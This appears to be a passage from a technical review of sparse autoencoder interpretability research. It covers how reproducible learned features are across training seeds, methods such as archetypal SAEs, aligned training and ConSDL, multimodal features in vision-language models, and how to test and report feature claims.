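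With two centroids, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the direction (0.75, 0.25, 0). No allowed weights give (1, −1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Fel and colleagues restrict directions this way because an unrestricted one may point outside the region where the model's activations occur, and editing the model along it may not engage any real mechanism.

Centroids lie inside the cloud of data, so averages of them cannot reach its edges, and reconstruction suffers. A relaxed version adds a small learned correction:

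$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

No row of $\Lambda$ may be longer than a chosen bound δ. With δ = 0.1, the direction in the example could move to (0.75, 0.25, 0.1).

### The case for archetypal SAEs

On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE had a stability of 0.927 over four runs, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE. It explained almost as much of the variance (89.3% against 89.5%). If the runs had found their directions independently, this would largely solve seed dependence.

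Fel and colleagues also ran a plausibility test to check whether the directions are meaningful. The test uses image classifiers, whose final layer has one weight vector per class. For each class, they found the decoder direction closest to that vector, then averaged the similarities across classes. With about 32,000 features and δ = 1, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.56 on ConvNeXt, 0.62 on ResNet and 0.50 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.17, 0.31 and 0.29 for the TopK SAE. The advantage depends on width. With 512 features on ConvNeXt and the same δ, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.12 and the TopK SAE 0.17.

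A dictionary that starts as a list of centroids could score well on this test before any training, because the average activation for pictures of one class probably points in much the same direction as that class's weights. Scoring the untrained centroids would show how much training adds.

The identifiability test uses twelve sets of artificial images, each image a collage of four objects from a known list of 9 to 20. The SAE has as many features as the list has objects, and the score is how accurately the best single feature detects each object. Archetypal SAEs without the correction scored 0.95 on DINOv2 and 0.96 on SigLIP's image encoder, while TopK scored 0.81 and 0.83. If the twelve sets covered each list length once, a detector that always answered "absent" would score about 0.71, and the archetypal SAEs would beat that baseline by at least twice as much as TopK. K-means alone scored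 only 0.77, which suggests that the centroids don't fully explain the archetypal SAEs' scores. However, k-means assigns each image to a single cluster, so it cannot report four objects at once.

Both tests compare a dictionary with a known answer. They are evidence that archetypal features can be useful, but they do not measure agreement between runs.

### Agreement at the end is not convergence

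In Fel and colleagues' code, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each decoder direction begins as one of the centroids. This produces the identical starting dictionaries that Brzozowski and Chung criticise.

To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint, they also trained a standard TopK SAE from the same centroids. For images, they used Fel and colleagues' public example, which trains on DINOv2 patch vectors from pictures of rabbits. For text, they used layer 6 of the language model Pythia-160M. They centred both datasets so that a common offset cannot raise the cosines. The distance in the table is one minus stability.

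| SAE and start | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Standard, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

With a shared start and no constraint, the standard SAE's runs agree much more closely than the archetypal SAE's. Adding the constraint makes runs with the same start drift further apart and also worsens reconstruction, especially on Pythia. Brzozowski and Chung report a fourth condition, an archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off, whose figures match the last row exactly. It performs the same computation as the standard SAE with a shared start, so the match confirms that the code is consistent but adds no further evidence.

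The constraint slowed convergence when Brzozowski and Chung tested it on Pythia with runs that started apart, a case the table does not cover. They gave each archetypal run its own random $W$ and $\Lambda$ but kept the centroids the same. Over 50 million tokens, the mean distance from each direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. For standard TopK SAEs, it fell to 0.17. Two unrelated dictionaries of this size would be about 0.87 apart, so the standard runs closed roughly 80% of that gap and the archetypal runs 60%.

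These experiments are strong evidence that the published stability value does not demonstrate convergence, but weaker evidence about how archetypal SAEs behave in general. They cover one image class and one layer of one language model, with no sweep of the settings and no random-start test on images. Brzozowski and Chung note that longer training might change the order. The rabbit SAEs explain only 54% to 57% of the variance, far below the 89% in Fel and colleagues' main experiment, so they may not behave like fully trained ones.

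A better test would repeat the ImageNet experiment with new centroids for each run, computed from a different k-means seed or a different half of the images. Another research group would also compute its own centroids, so replication depends on agreement between runs whose centroids differ.

### Aligning the encoder with the decoder

Another method constrains how each feature's encoder row relates to its decoder direction. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, define a feature's alignment score as the dot product of the two:

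$$a_i = w_i \cdot v_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the encoder row and $v_i$ the decoder direction. If an input is exactly $2v_i$ and there are no offsets, the feature's activation is $2a_i$, so a score of 1 means that the feature reads back the same amount that it writes. In SAEs on three language models, many features scored near 1, but a second group scored near 0. Features with low scores tended to lack a counterpart in another SAE (correlation 0.65) and to have less accurate labels (0.32).

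Aligned training fixes every score at 1. The SAE learns a free vector $u_i$ for each feature and computes the encoder row from it:

$$w_i = u_i + \frac{1 - u_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}\, v_i$$

If $v_i$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $u_i$ is (1, 0), their dot product is 0.6, so the formula adds 0.4 times $v_i$ to $u_i$ and gives (1.24, 0.32). The new row's dot product with $v_i$ is 0.744 + 0.256 = 1. The row can still point in a different direction from $v_i$, which leaves more freedom than making the two identical. Brzozowski and Chung found that making them identical reduced reconstruction quality, while aligned training improved it.

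Aligned training can be a fair test of convergence because, unlike a shared start, it does not place runs close together at the beginning. The evidence comes only from language models. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest-neighbour distances between seeds were lower with aligned training throughout the run. This is a single comparison at one layer and width.

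Dead features could account for part of the improvement. About 20% of features were dead in the standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features, and aligned training reduced this almost to zero. If live features had an average cosine of 0.8 with their neighbours in another run and dead ones 0.1, the mean would be 0.66 with 20% dead and 0.80 with none, even though no live feature had become more reproducible. Comparing only live features would remove this effect. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as alive only if the cosine between its encoder row and decoder direction exceeds 0.1.

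### Solving for the activations instead of guessing them

An ordinary encoder computes every activation in one pass, so it can activate unneeded features when directions overlap. For example, if two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the encoder's rows equal those directions, the input (1, 0) produces activations of 1 and 0.6, although the first feature alone would reconstruct it perfectly. A negative offset could reduce the second activation to zero here, but it would also weaken that feature on inputs that do contain it.

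Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspect that such errors mislead the decoder during training and send different runs to different dictionaries. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the non-negative activations $f$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}} f \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The search takes 30 small steps. With λ = 0.1, the ideal result in the example is 0.9 for the first feature and 0 for the second. A few more steps then adjust the active features without the penalty, which restores the first activation to 1. Training updates the decoder only after these steps, and adds a second penalty when two features active on the same input have nearly the same direction.

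Choi and colleagues first tried this on synthetic data with known features. With 3,072 equally common true features, TopK recovered their directions with a mean cosine of 0.98. With 12,288 true features, the mean cosine was only 0.18. ConSDL's recovery was nearly perfect in all 16 settings, including those where some features were far more common than others. However, the synthetic inputs are sparse sums of independent features, as the method assumes.

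The tests on real models covered CLIP's image encoder, DINOv2 and the language models GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Each configuration had three seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the data order. The table averages results over the four models, three widths and three sparsity levels. Activation agreement is the mean correlation between the activations of matched features. Choi and colleagues call it MCC, a name Song and colleagues use for a score based on directions. A feature is usable if it is neither dead nor a near-copy of another.

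| Method | Decoder cosine | Activation agreement | Usable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 98% |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |

ConSDL has the best average on both measures of agreement, decoder cosine and activation agreement. Its headline 17.6% gain in decoder cosine is relative to the average of the other six methods. Compared with the strongest alternative on each model, the gain is 1.9%, and on Pythia ConSDL is slightly behind. Activation agreement improves more, by 13.3% over the strongest alternative. On CLIP, decoder cosine was 0.78 for ConSDL and 0.67 for TopK.

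MP-SAE picks features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones left over. Its high decoder cosine is partly misleading because many of its features are near-copies. If both runs contain ten copies of one common direction, that direction contributes ten closely matched pairs to the average. Choi and colleagues measured this effect by training ConSDL on CLIP without the similarity penalty. The decoder cosine was 0.85, but almost half of the 12,288 features were duplicates. After they removed near-copies, the cosine fell to 0.78, the same as with the penalty. The penalty therefore produces a more varied dictionary without making its features more reproducible.

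iSAE is the method that Nelson and colleagues developed from their conditions for when two runs must agree. It allows negative activations, so one direction can replace a pair of opposites, and it penalises dictionaries in which different sparse codes give nearly the same vector. Nelson and colleagues report better stability than TopK. Choi and colleagues' comparison confirms this for directions but gives iSAE the lowest activation agreement of all. Their results may understate it. On CLIP, iSAE averaged 0.40 over nine settings, but a separate analysis of one of those settings found 0.59, higher than TopK. When activations can be negative, a pair with opposite directions has a negative correlation unless one sign is reversed, and a difference in how the two analyses handled signs could explain the gap.

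Choi and colleagues left archetypal SAEs out of the comparison because they could not find settings at which these SAEs trained reliably. They also chose the sparsity penalties for ReLU and ConSDL partly by the agreement score itself. This favours those two methods over the TopK family. Several other settings for ConSDL beat the alternatives on CLIP at the smallest width, so its lead there doesn't depend on a single setting.

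### Agreement across seeds but not across widths

At the largest width on CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 features had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 with their matches in the other two runs, compared with about 4,000 for the ReLU SAE. Many of ConSDL's additional features represent parts of a concept that the ReLU SAE covers with one feature. For example, the ReLU SAE has one "beer bottle" feature, while ConSDL has five related features for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass.

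These finer features recur across seeds, but they depend on the dictionary's width. A ConSDL dictionary with 3,072 features has one for golden retrievers, while the dictionary with 12,288 has six related features, for properties such as fur, tails and muzzle shape. Their cosine similarities with the original feature are 0.65 to 0.75, whereas the ReLU SAE has almost the same retriever feature at both widths, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Across the four models, 45% to 55% of ConSDL's reproducible features at the smaller width had at least two counterparts at the larger one, compared with 12% to 37% for ReLU. Sparsity also differed between the two dictionaries, so width may not be the only cause.

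Training ConSDL with another seed at the same width will therefore recover much the same features, but training it at a different width may produce different features for the same model. The result also comes from small models, and none of the tests includes CLIP's text encoder or the language model in a system such as LLaVA.

### Consistency between images and text

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* uses "consistent" to mean something other than agreement between runs. Weiduo Liao, Yunqiao Yang and Ying Wei trained SAEs on image patches and text tokens together in the multimodal language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They found that in an ordinary SAE, a feature for a park bench may also be active on patches of grass.

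The method first divides each image into regions by grouping patches that are close together and attend strongly to each other in the model, with attention averaged over all layers. It then adds two penalties on the activations. One encourages a feature to cover a whole region, and the other encourages different regions to use different features.

At layer 15, the penalties raised the overlap between a feature's active patches and a meaningful image region from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect fit. At layer 5, the share of features whose image and text examples had matching descriptions rose by 4.3%. The penalties apply only to image patches, so the improvement on text is indirect. Because both modalities use the same features, a bench feature that stops responding to grass may also be easier to match with the word "bench".

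These results concern agreement between modalities and between patches within one SAE, so they do not show that another seed would give the same features. One run could have a feature that covers a whole dog and matches the word "dog", while another has separate features for the head and the legs, each with its own matching words. Both SAEs would score well. Because the regions come from the frozen model and are the same in every run, they might also make dictionaries from different runs more similar, but testing this would require repeated runs.

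### Runs can agree on an arbitrary answer

Starting every run from the same directions can make the runs agree even when the data fit other directions equally well. In the previous section's circle of hues, two different sets of four directions give equally good reconstructions. If every run starts from the same one of these sets, training should leave the directions where they are, and stability is 1 whichever set was used. Choosing the starting directions with k-means is still arbitrary, because its centroids on an evenly filled circle depend on its own seed.

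A constraint can also make runs agree, even when they start from different random weights. If a rule required one direction to point at red, all runs would converge on red because of the rule. Convergence from random starts is better evidence than convergence from a shared start, but it is best to vary the constraint as well. With ConSDL, this means changing the similarity penalty and the width. The golden retriever example shows that a feature can recur with a new seed and still split when these settings change.

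The alternative is to leave training alone and keep only the features that appear in several independent runs. A researcher might train five SAEs, take one as the reference and keep each of its features that has a match in at least three of the other four. If the runs are independent, a feature with a 95% chance of appearing in each run passes this filter 99% of the time, and one with a 25% chance passes 5% of the time. Requiring a match in all four would reduce that 5% to 0.4%, but would also discard 19% of the features with a 95% chance.

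Li found many pairs of features with cosines above 0.7 that changed an image encoder's output in different ways, so the filter should use a higher cosine threshold or compare what the two features add at the layer. The features that remain will explain less variance than the full SAE did, so anyone who lists them should also report the loss.

Filtering for features that recur across runs cannot make a rare feature such as "yaks" more reproducible, and it discards features that divide a real structure at arbitrary points. It can also keep errors that occur in every run, such as merged features at a low k. Arbitrary directions also pass the filter if the runs divide a shape such as the hue circle finely enough.

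At the largest width on CLIP, ConSDL takes about ten times as long to train per token as TopK, so training five TopK runs for filtering takes about half as long as training one ConSDL run. ConSDL is also about 23 times slower at computing activations after training. However, more of its features recur, and a group with enough compute for several ConSDL runs could filter those instead.

Either way, the runs must start from different decoders. In Brzozowski and Chung's rabbit experiment, standard SAEs that started from the same decoder ended with an average cosine similarity of 0.93. A filter on cosine similarity would therefore keep most of their features, including any whose directions came mainly from the initial centroids.

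## What can a table of features show about a vision-language model?

Suppose a published feature table has a row labelled "umbrella", with sixteen photographs of umbrellas beside it. A reader might draw several conclusions, each of which needs different evidence. They might conclude from the row that the feature responds to umbrellas, that the model represents umbrellas, or that the feature affects the model's answers about them. They might also conclude from the whole table that some share of the model's features has a property, such as responding only to images.

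| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | Does the seed matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | This feature is active on umbrellas | New inputs with and without umbrellas | Not if the claim is about this SAE only |
| Representation | The model's activations contain information about umbrellas | A test on the activations themselves, with an untrained model as a control | Only if the claim is that something is absent |
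| Effect | Removing this feature changes answers about umbrellas | An edit to the model, compared with similar edits to other features | Not for this one direction |
| Share | Most features respond to a single modality | The whole dictionary, at several seeds and settings | Yes |

One SAE from one seed can support a claim about what a feature responds to, if someone tests the claim on held-out data. It is weaker evidence for the share of features of a given kind, because that share depends on every feature that training happened to put in the dictionary.

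### Does the feature respond to what its label describes?

The top examples in a feature table show whether the images that activate a feature most strongly resemble one another. The monosemanticity score that Pach and colleagues use turns this into a number. They pass a large set of unseen images through a separate encoder, DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of each pair of images. They also rescale the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, giving $a_n$ for image $n$. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly the feature is active on both images:

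$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Under that formula, a feature that is active on few images could not score near 1. Many such features do, so the reported scores probably come from the version above.

Suppose three images have similarities of 0.8 (first and second), 0.1 (first and third) and 0.2 (second and third). A feature with activations of 1, 0.5 and 0 scores 0.8, because only the first pair has nonzero weight. A neuron with activations of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.39.

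Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They showed people two grids, each with the 16 images that most activate one unit, and asked which grid looked more focused on one thing. The majority of three raters agreed with the score on 79% of 1,000 pairs. Agreement was about 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 90% for the widest gaps. The study deliberately included many wide gaps, whereas most features in a real dictionary have similar scores. The score is therefore better at separating very good features from very poor ones than at ranking typical ones.

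The best score in a dictionary is also a poor guide to the rest. In a BatchTopK SAE with 49,152 features on CLIP's final embedding, the best feature scored 1.00, but the mean was 0.13, still well above the neurons' mean of 0.01. The scores depend on the encoder used to measure similarity. Replacing DINOv2 with a CLIP encoder raises the neurons' mean to 0.48 and the SAE's to 0.56.

Sparsity has a large effect on the score, as a sweep of k on the same embedding shows:

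| k | Variance explained | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

Anyone who chose k by this score alone would pick k = 1 and leave more than two-thirds of the variance unexplained. A very low k also makes it more likely that separate properties are merged into one feature, which can still score well if those properties usually appear in the same photographs.

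A high score shows that the images activating a feature are alike, but not how many similar images fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this on language models. For each feature, they collected 15 text samples that activate it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method doesn't use the feature's label, so a poor label can't lower the result.

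The researchers applied the method to an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were fair tests, human raters compared some of those that failed to activate the feature with the original samples. They rated 79% of these failures "indistinguishable" from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

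About 6% of the readable features therefore miss at least half of what they seem to detect. The figure for the whole dictionary could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when the text was shortened, which together made up 79% of the features sampled. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. Absorption might partly explain this, since a wide SAE has more specific features that can fire in place of a general one.

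The same test would be straightforward for images. A researcher could collect new photographs of umbrellas, in rain and sun, open and closed, and count how many activate the "umbrella" feature. The researcher would have to choose the photographs without using the feature's activation, because selecting by activation would exclude the umbrella photographs that don't activate it.

### Does the model represent the concept?

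A feature can respond to umbrellas even if the model has learned nothing about them. Nearly identical photographs produce nearly identical activations whatever the model's weights are, so an SAE on an untrained encoder could still have a feature that responds to snow scenes because of their colour and brightness.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and found that automatic labels scored about as well on models with random weights as on trained ones. This agrees with the earlier result for a random copy of GPT-2. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that training taught a model the concept. Pach and colleagues compare SAE features with CLIP's own neurons, which shows the benefit of the SAE but not how an SAE on an untrained CLIP would score.

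Olson and colleagues used a different control on DINOv2, comparing SAE features with random vectors and the encoder's original dimensions. They counted how many of each covered more than 99% of the ImageNet classes under a single WordNet concept. Over all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features did, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the 61,440 original dimensions. This is good evidence that the SAE finds directions that are more meaningful than random ones, though only about one feature in a thousand met this threshold. The random vectors only test what the SAE's training adds, so measuring the effect of the encoder's own training would require a comparison with an untrained DINOv2.

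Training a linear classifier on the model's activations is a more direct test of what the model represents than looking for an SAE feature. If the classifier can recognise umbrellas in new photographs, the information is present, whether or not the dictionary has a feature for it. This test matters most for claims that a model doesn't represent something. Stevens and colleagues found features for Germany and Brazil in CLIP but nothing comparable in DINOv2, and attributed the difference to CLIP's training on language. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison relies on one dictionary per model. DINOv2's SAE could have missed a direction for Brazilian scenes, just as one run on SigLIP 2 can fail to find a yak feature. A classifier trained to recognise Brazilian scenes from DINOv2's activations would be a better test.

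### Does the feature affect the output?

To test an effect, researchers change a feature inside the model and observe the output. In edits such as the suppression of the "sand" feature, Stevens and colleagues change one feature's activation from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, decode the altered code as $\hat{x}'$ and add back the original reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$. The edited vector simplifies to

$$x' = (x - \hat{x}) + \hat{x}' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\, v_i$$

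The reconstruction cancels out, so even an SAE that reconstructs poorly allows a precise edit. The SAE supplies only the direction $v_i$ and the amount to add or remove. The result describes how the model responds to that direction, and it holds even if no other training run finds the same feature.

A classifier built on CLIP correctly identified a photograph of a blue jay. When Stevens and colleagues reduced a "blue feathers" feature, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. This change would be expected if the feature represents blue feathers, but the test used a single photograph and a feature they found by browsing. Stronger evidence would come from making the same edit to every blue jay photograph in a test set and comparing the effect with that of removing an unrelated feature that contributes equally to the activations.

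Pach and colleagues tested steering on a larger scale. They asked LLaVA to name what an image showed in exactly one word while they fixed one SAE feature in its CLIP encoder at an activation of 100. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the word was to the 16 images that most activate the feature. With a blank white image and 1,000 features, steering raised the similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Correct pairs of images and class names average 0.283, and random pairs average 0.185, so steering moved the answer from about 28% to 76% of the way between a random word and the right one. The rise was about the same on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ten features.

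These results show that many of the features can push the model towards the concept in their top images. But an activation of 100 on every image token may be far outside the normal range. The same caution applies to their removal of knives from a description, which involved setting a "knife" feature to negative values that the SAE never produces. Steering shows what a direction can make the model do, but setting the feature to zero on ordinary photographs, as Li's ablations do, better tests what it contributes there.

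The effect of removing a feature also depends on the layer. LLaVA-Next seems to make little use of its image tokens after layer 12, so removing one image feature at layer 20 may have no visible effect even if its label is accurate.

### A case with one seed: false alarms on building sites

In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) used several of these tests on the same model to investigate why vision-language models report danger when a construction worker is standing well away from an excavator. The study used 355 pairs of edited photographs, each showing the same worker near the excavator in one image and far from it in the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hazard" for 76% of the far images.

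The model's activations contained better information than its answers. Zhou measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random near image above a random far one, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear classifier on the activations at language layer 21 reached 0.82 on pairs not used in training, while the model's own hazard score reached 0.68. Information can therefore be present in a model without fully affecting its output.

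Zhou also trained TopK SAEs at five sites in Qwen, each with four times as many features as activation dimensions, k = 32 and seed 42. For each property, Zhou picked the best single feature on one part of the data and tested it on the rest, to guard against features that matched the property by chance.

| Property | Site | Best SAE feature | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker present | Projector | 0.857 | 1.000 |
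| Excavator present | Vision layer 27 | 0.826 | 0.999 |
| Worker near or far | Language layer 21 | 0.548 | 0.823 |

The results show that this dictionary has features that respond to workers and excavators on held-out images, but its best feature for distance does barely better than guessing. From this, Zhou infers that the model represents this relation across many units instead of in one identifiable feature.

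The data don't fully support this inference. A linear classifier reads activations along a single direction, so layer 21 has a direction that separates near from far fairly well, but the SAE has no feature that matches it. One reason could be the SAE's training images, about three-quarters of which were everyday photographs from COCO, where a worker's distance from an excavator rarely matters. Other possible reasons are the value of k, the variance that the SAEs leave unexplained (16% to 21%) and the seed.

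Training the linear classifier on the SAE's reconstructions would show whether the SAE discards the relation or spreads it across several features. Retraining the SAE with other seeds and values of k would show whether 0.548 is typical.

The representation claim also has limits. The distance classifier's AUROC fell to 0.52 when Zhou applied it to unedited photographs of construction sites, so it may have learned something specific to the edited scenes. The study's main conclusion, that the worker's presence affects the answer more than the worker's position does, does not depend on the SAEs or their seeds. Removing the worker from the scenes lowered the rate of "hazard" answers from 76% to 11%.

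### What share of features is multimodal?

Papadimitriou and colleagues provide the best-known share for vision-language embeddings. Their modality score compares a feature's mean activation on images with its mean activation on text:

$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{image}} + \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

A feature with a mean of 0.03 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.75. Each modality has its own mean, so having more captions than images does not by itself shift the score.

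In CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, most features scored near 0 or 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each feature by its energy, almost all the weight was near 0 or 1. They conclude that most features respond to a single modality.

A feature that is active only on images or only on text does not necessarily encode modality itself, because its decoder direction can be almost neutral between the two. In a separate test, the researchers projected the embeddings onto each decoder direction and checked how well the result separated images from text. Many directions did hardly better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, although many high-energy ones separated the two almost perfectly.

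Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to thresholding. An SAE keeps only its largest values, so a small difference between modalities can become a large one. As an illustration, suppose a feature's values before thresholding are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each modality, and the average is slightly higher for images than for text. With a gap of 0.5 between the averages, the best possible cut-off would correctly classify only 60% of inputs as image or text, and with a gap of 1, 69%. The table gives the modality score in this example when the SAE sets every value below a threshold to zero.

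| Threshold above the text average | Captions that activate the feature | Modality score, gap of 0.5 | Modality score, gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The direction is the same in every row, but the feature looks more like an image feature as the threshold rises. A sparser SAE on the same model could therefore have a larger share of single-modality features, so reports of that share should include the sparsity setting.

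Thresholding is probably not the whole explanation, because in this example a nearly neutral direction still doesn't reach 0.99. The test for neutrality used the decoder direction, but the encoder row determines when a feature is active, and that row can respond to modality even if the decoder direction does not. Very rare features also reach the extremes by chance, since a feature that is active on a single input must score 0 or 1. Energy weighting removes the problem of rare features, but it gives most weight to features that may largely reconstruct the average image or caption.

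If few features are shared, the model must match images with text in some other way. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for pairs consisting of an image feature and a text feature. The bridge score of features $i$ and $j$ is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_i(\text{image})\, f_j(\text{caption})\big] \times \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

where the average covers matching images and captions. A high score means that the two features are often active on the same pair and have similar directions. In CLIP, a text feature for "banana" has high scores with image features for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut into pieces. The score favours common features, because two features that are active on half of all pairs will often coincide even if they are unrelated. Subtracting the coincidence expected by chance would correct this.

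Rajaram and colleagues found more sharing in LLaVA-Next, based on human raters' descriptions of each feature's image and text examples. The proportion of features with matching descriptions grew in later layers, as did the proportion of neurons.

The two results could both be true even if they came from the same model, because the modality score compares how active a feature is on images and on text, while the human test checks whether it has the same meaning in both. A "boots" feature that is 100 times as active on images as on text has a modality score of 0.99, which makes it an image feature. But if its few text examples are also about boots, Rajaram and colleagues' raters would call it multimodal.

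Rajaram and colleagues' estimate is also imprecise. They seem to have rated 25 SAE features per layer, and in a sample that small, a true share of 50% could easily be measured as anywhere from 30% to 70%. The general trend over five layers is more believable than the value for any one layer.

Neither group reports its share for more than one seed or sparsity level. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared five SigLIP 2 dictionaries, but only to measure stability. A share can be reproducible even if the individual features are not, just as two opinion polls of different people can give similar results. For example, if each of 4,096 features had an independent 50% chance of being an image feature, the share would typically vary by less than one percentage point between seeds.

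The training settings are therefore a greater concern than the seed. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the proportion of image features rises with the proportion of images in the training data. The claim that most features respond to one modality held for all four models and is a reasonable summary of these SAEs, but an exact percentage would reflect the training mixture and sparsity level as much as the model.

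### Generating hypotheses or putting consistency first

Stevens and colleagues treat SAE features as hypotheses. A feature's top images suggest what the model might use, and a controlled edit tests that hypothesis. On this view, a feature need not recur in other SAEs. If suppressing the "blue feathers" direction changed CLIP's classification of most blue jays and unrelated edits did not, the feature's absence from a second SAE would be no reason to doubt the result.

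Song and colleagues argue that the field should prioritize consistency between training runs and that papers should routinely measure it. If each run produces a different list, one group can't build on another's features, and nobody can tell which features come from the model and which from the training run.

The disagreement is mostly about how much a conclusion still depends on the dictionary after testing. A conclusion about a single feature depends on it very little if the feature has been tested with a careful edit, and Stevens and colleagues' approach is sound for that purpose. The case for consistency is stronger for claims about what a model lacks, what its main concepts are or how many of them are multimodal, because editing one feature can't check those claims. Many papers make both kinds of claim from one dictionary.

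Testing many features also produces false positives. A researcher who tests 1,000 features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 50 to pass even if none has any effect. Checking which features recur in a second run is an easy way to decide which to test first, as long as some rare but interesting ones are tested too.

### A reporting template for one feature

The row below shows what a feature table could report for an "umbrella" feature at layer 8 of LLaVA-Next. All values are illustrative.

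| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| SAE | BatchTopK, 32,768 features, k = 40; seed sets starting weights and data order |
| Label and its source | "Umbrellas", from the top 16 training images |
| Energy | 0.004 on captioned photographs; active on 0.5% of image tokens with a mean strength of 0.8 |
| Recurrence in other seeds | 4 of 4; median decoder cosine 0.95; layer error at most 0.25 in each |
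| Presence across sparsity levels | Found in 1, 4, 5, 5 and 2 of five seeds at k = 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 |
| Held-out label test | Active on 150 of 2,000 new photographs; 138 of the 150 show umbrellas, out of 200 that do |
| Ablation effect | Answers mentioning the umbrella fall from 91% to 64%; with a control feature, from 91% to 90% |

For an SAE with a sparsity penalty, the presence field would list values of λ and the L0 at each one. The runs for this field can come from a sweep that repeats every setting with the same seeds. Both recurrence fields should use the same matching rule, which authors should choose before they look at the results.

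In the label test, 92% of the photographs that activate the feature show an umbrella (138 of 150), but the feature is active on only 69% of the photographs that show one (138 of 200). A researcher could use it to find examples of umbrellas, but not to count them. The people who judge the photographs should not know which ones activate the feature.

The ablation is evidence that the feature affects the model's answers, because ablating a control feature, chosen to make an equally large contribution to the activations, changes almost nothing. But the model still mentions the umbrella in 64% of its answers after the ablation, so the feature can't be its only source of information about the umbrella.

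A "yak" feature might pass the label test even though it has very low energy and recurs in only one of four other seeds. It would still be worth publishing, with its recurrence stated beside the label, for someone who studies rare animals. Leaving such rows out of the table would make the dictionary look more stable than it is.

A single row can't show what share of features are of a given kind, so the table also needs a summary of the whole dictionary. The summary should give the number of live features, how the authors chose the displayed rows, and each share with its range over seeds and settings. An illustrative entry might read: "Modality score between 0.2 and 0.8: 14% to 17% of live features over five seeds at k = 40; 8% to 10% at k = 10; 22% to 26% at k = 160."
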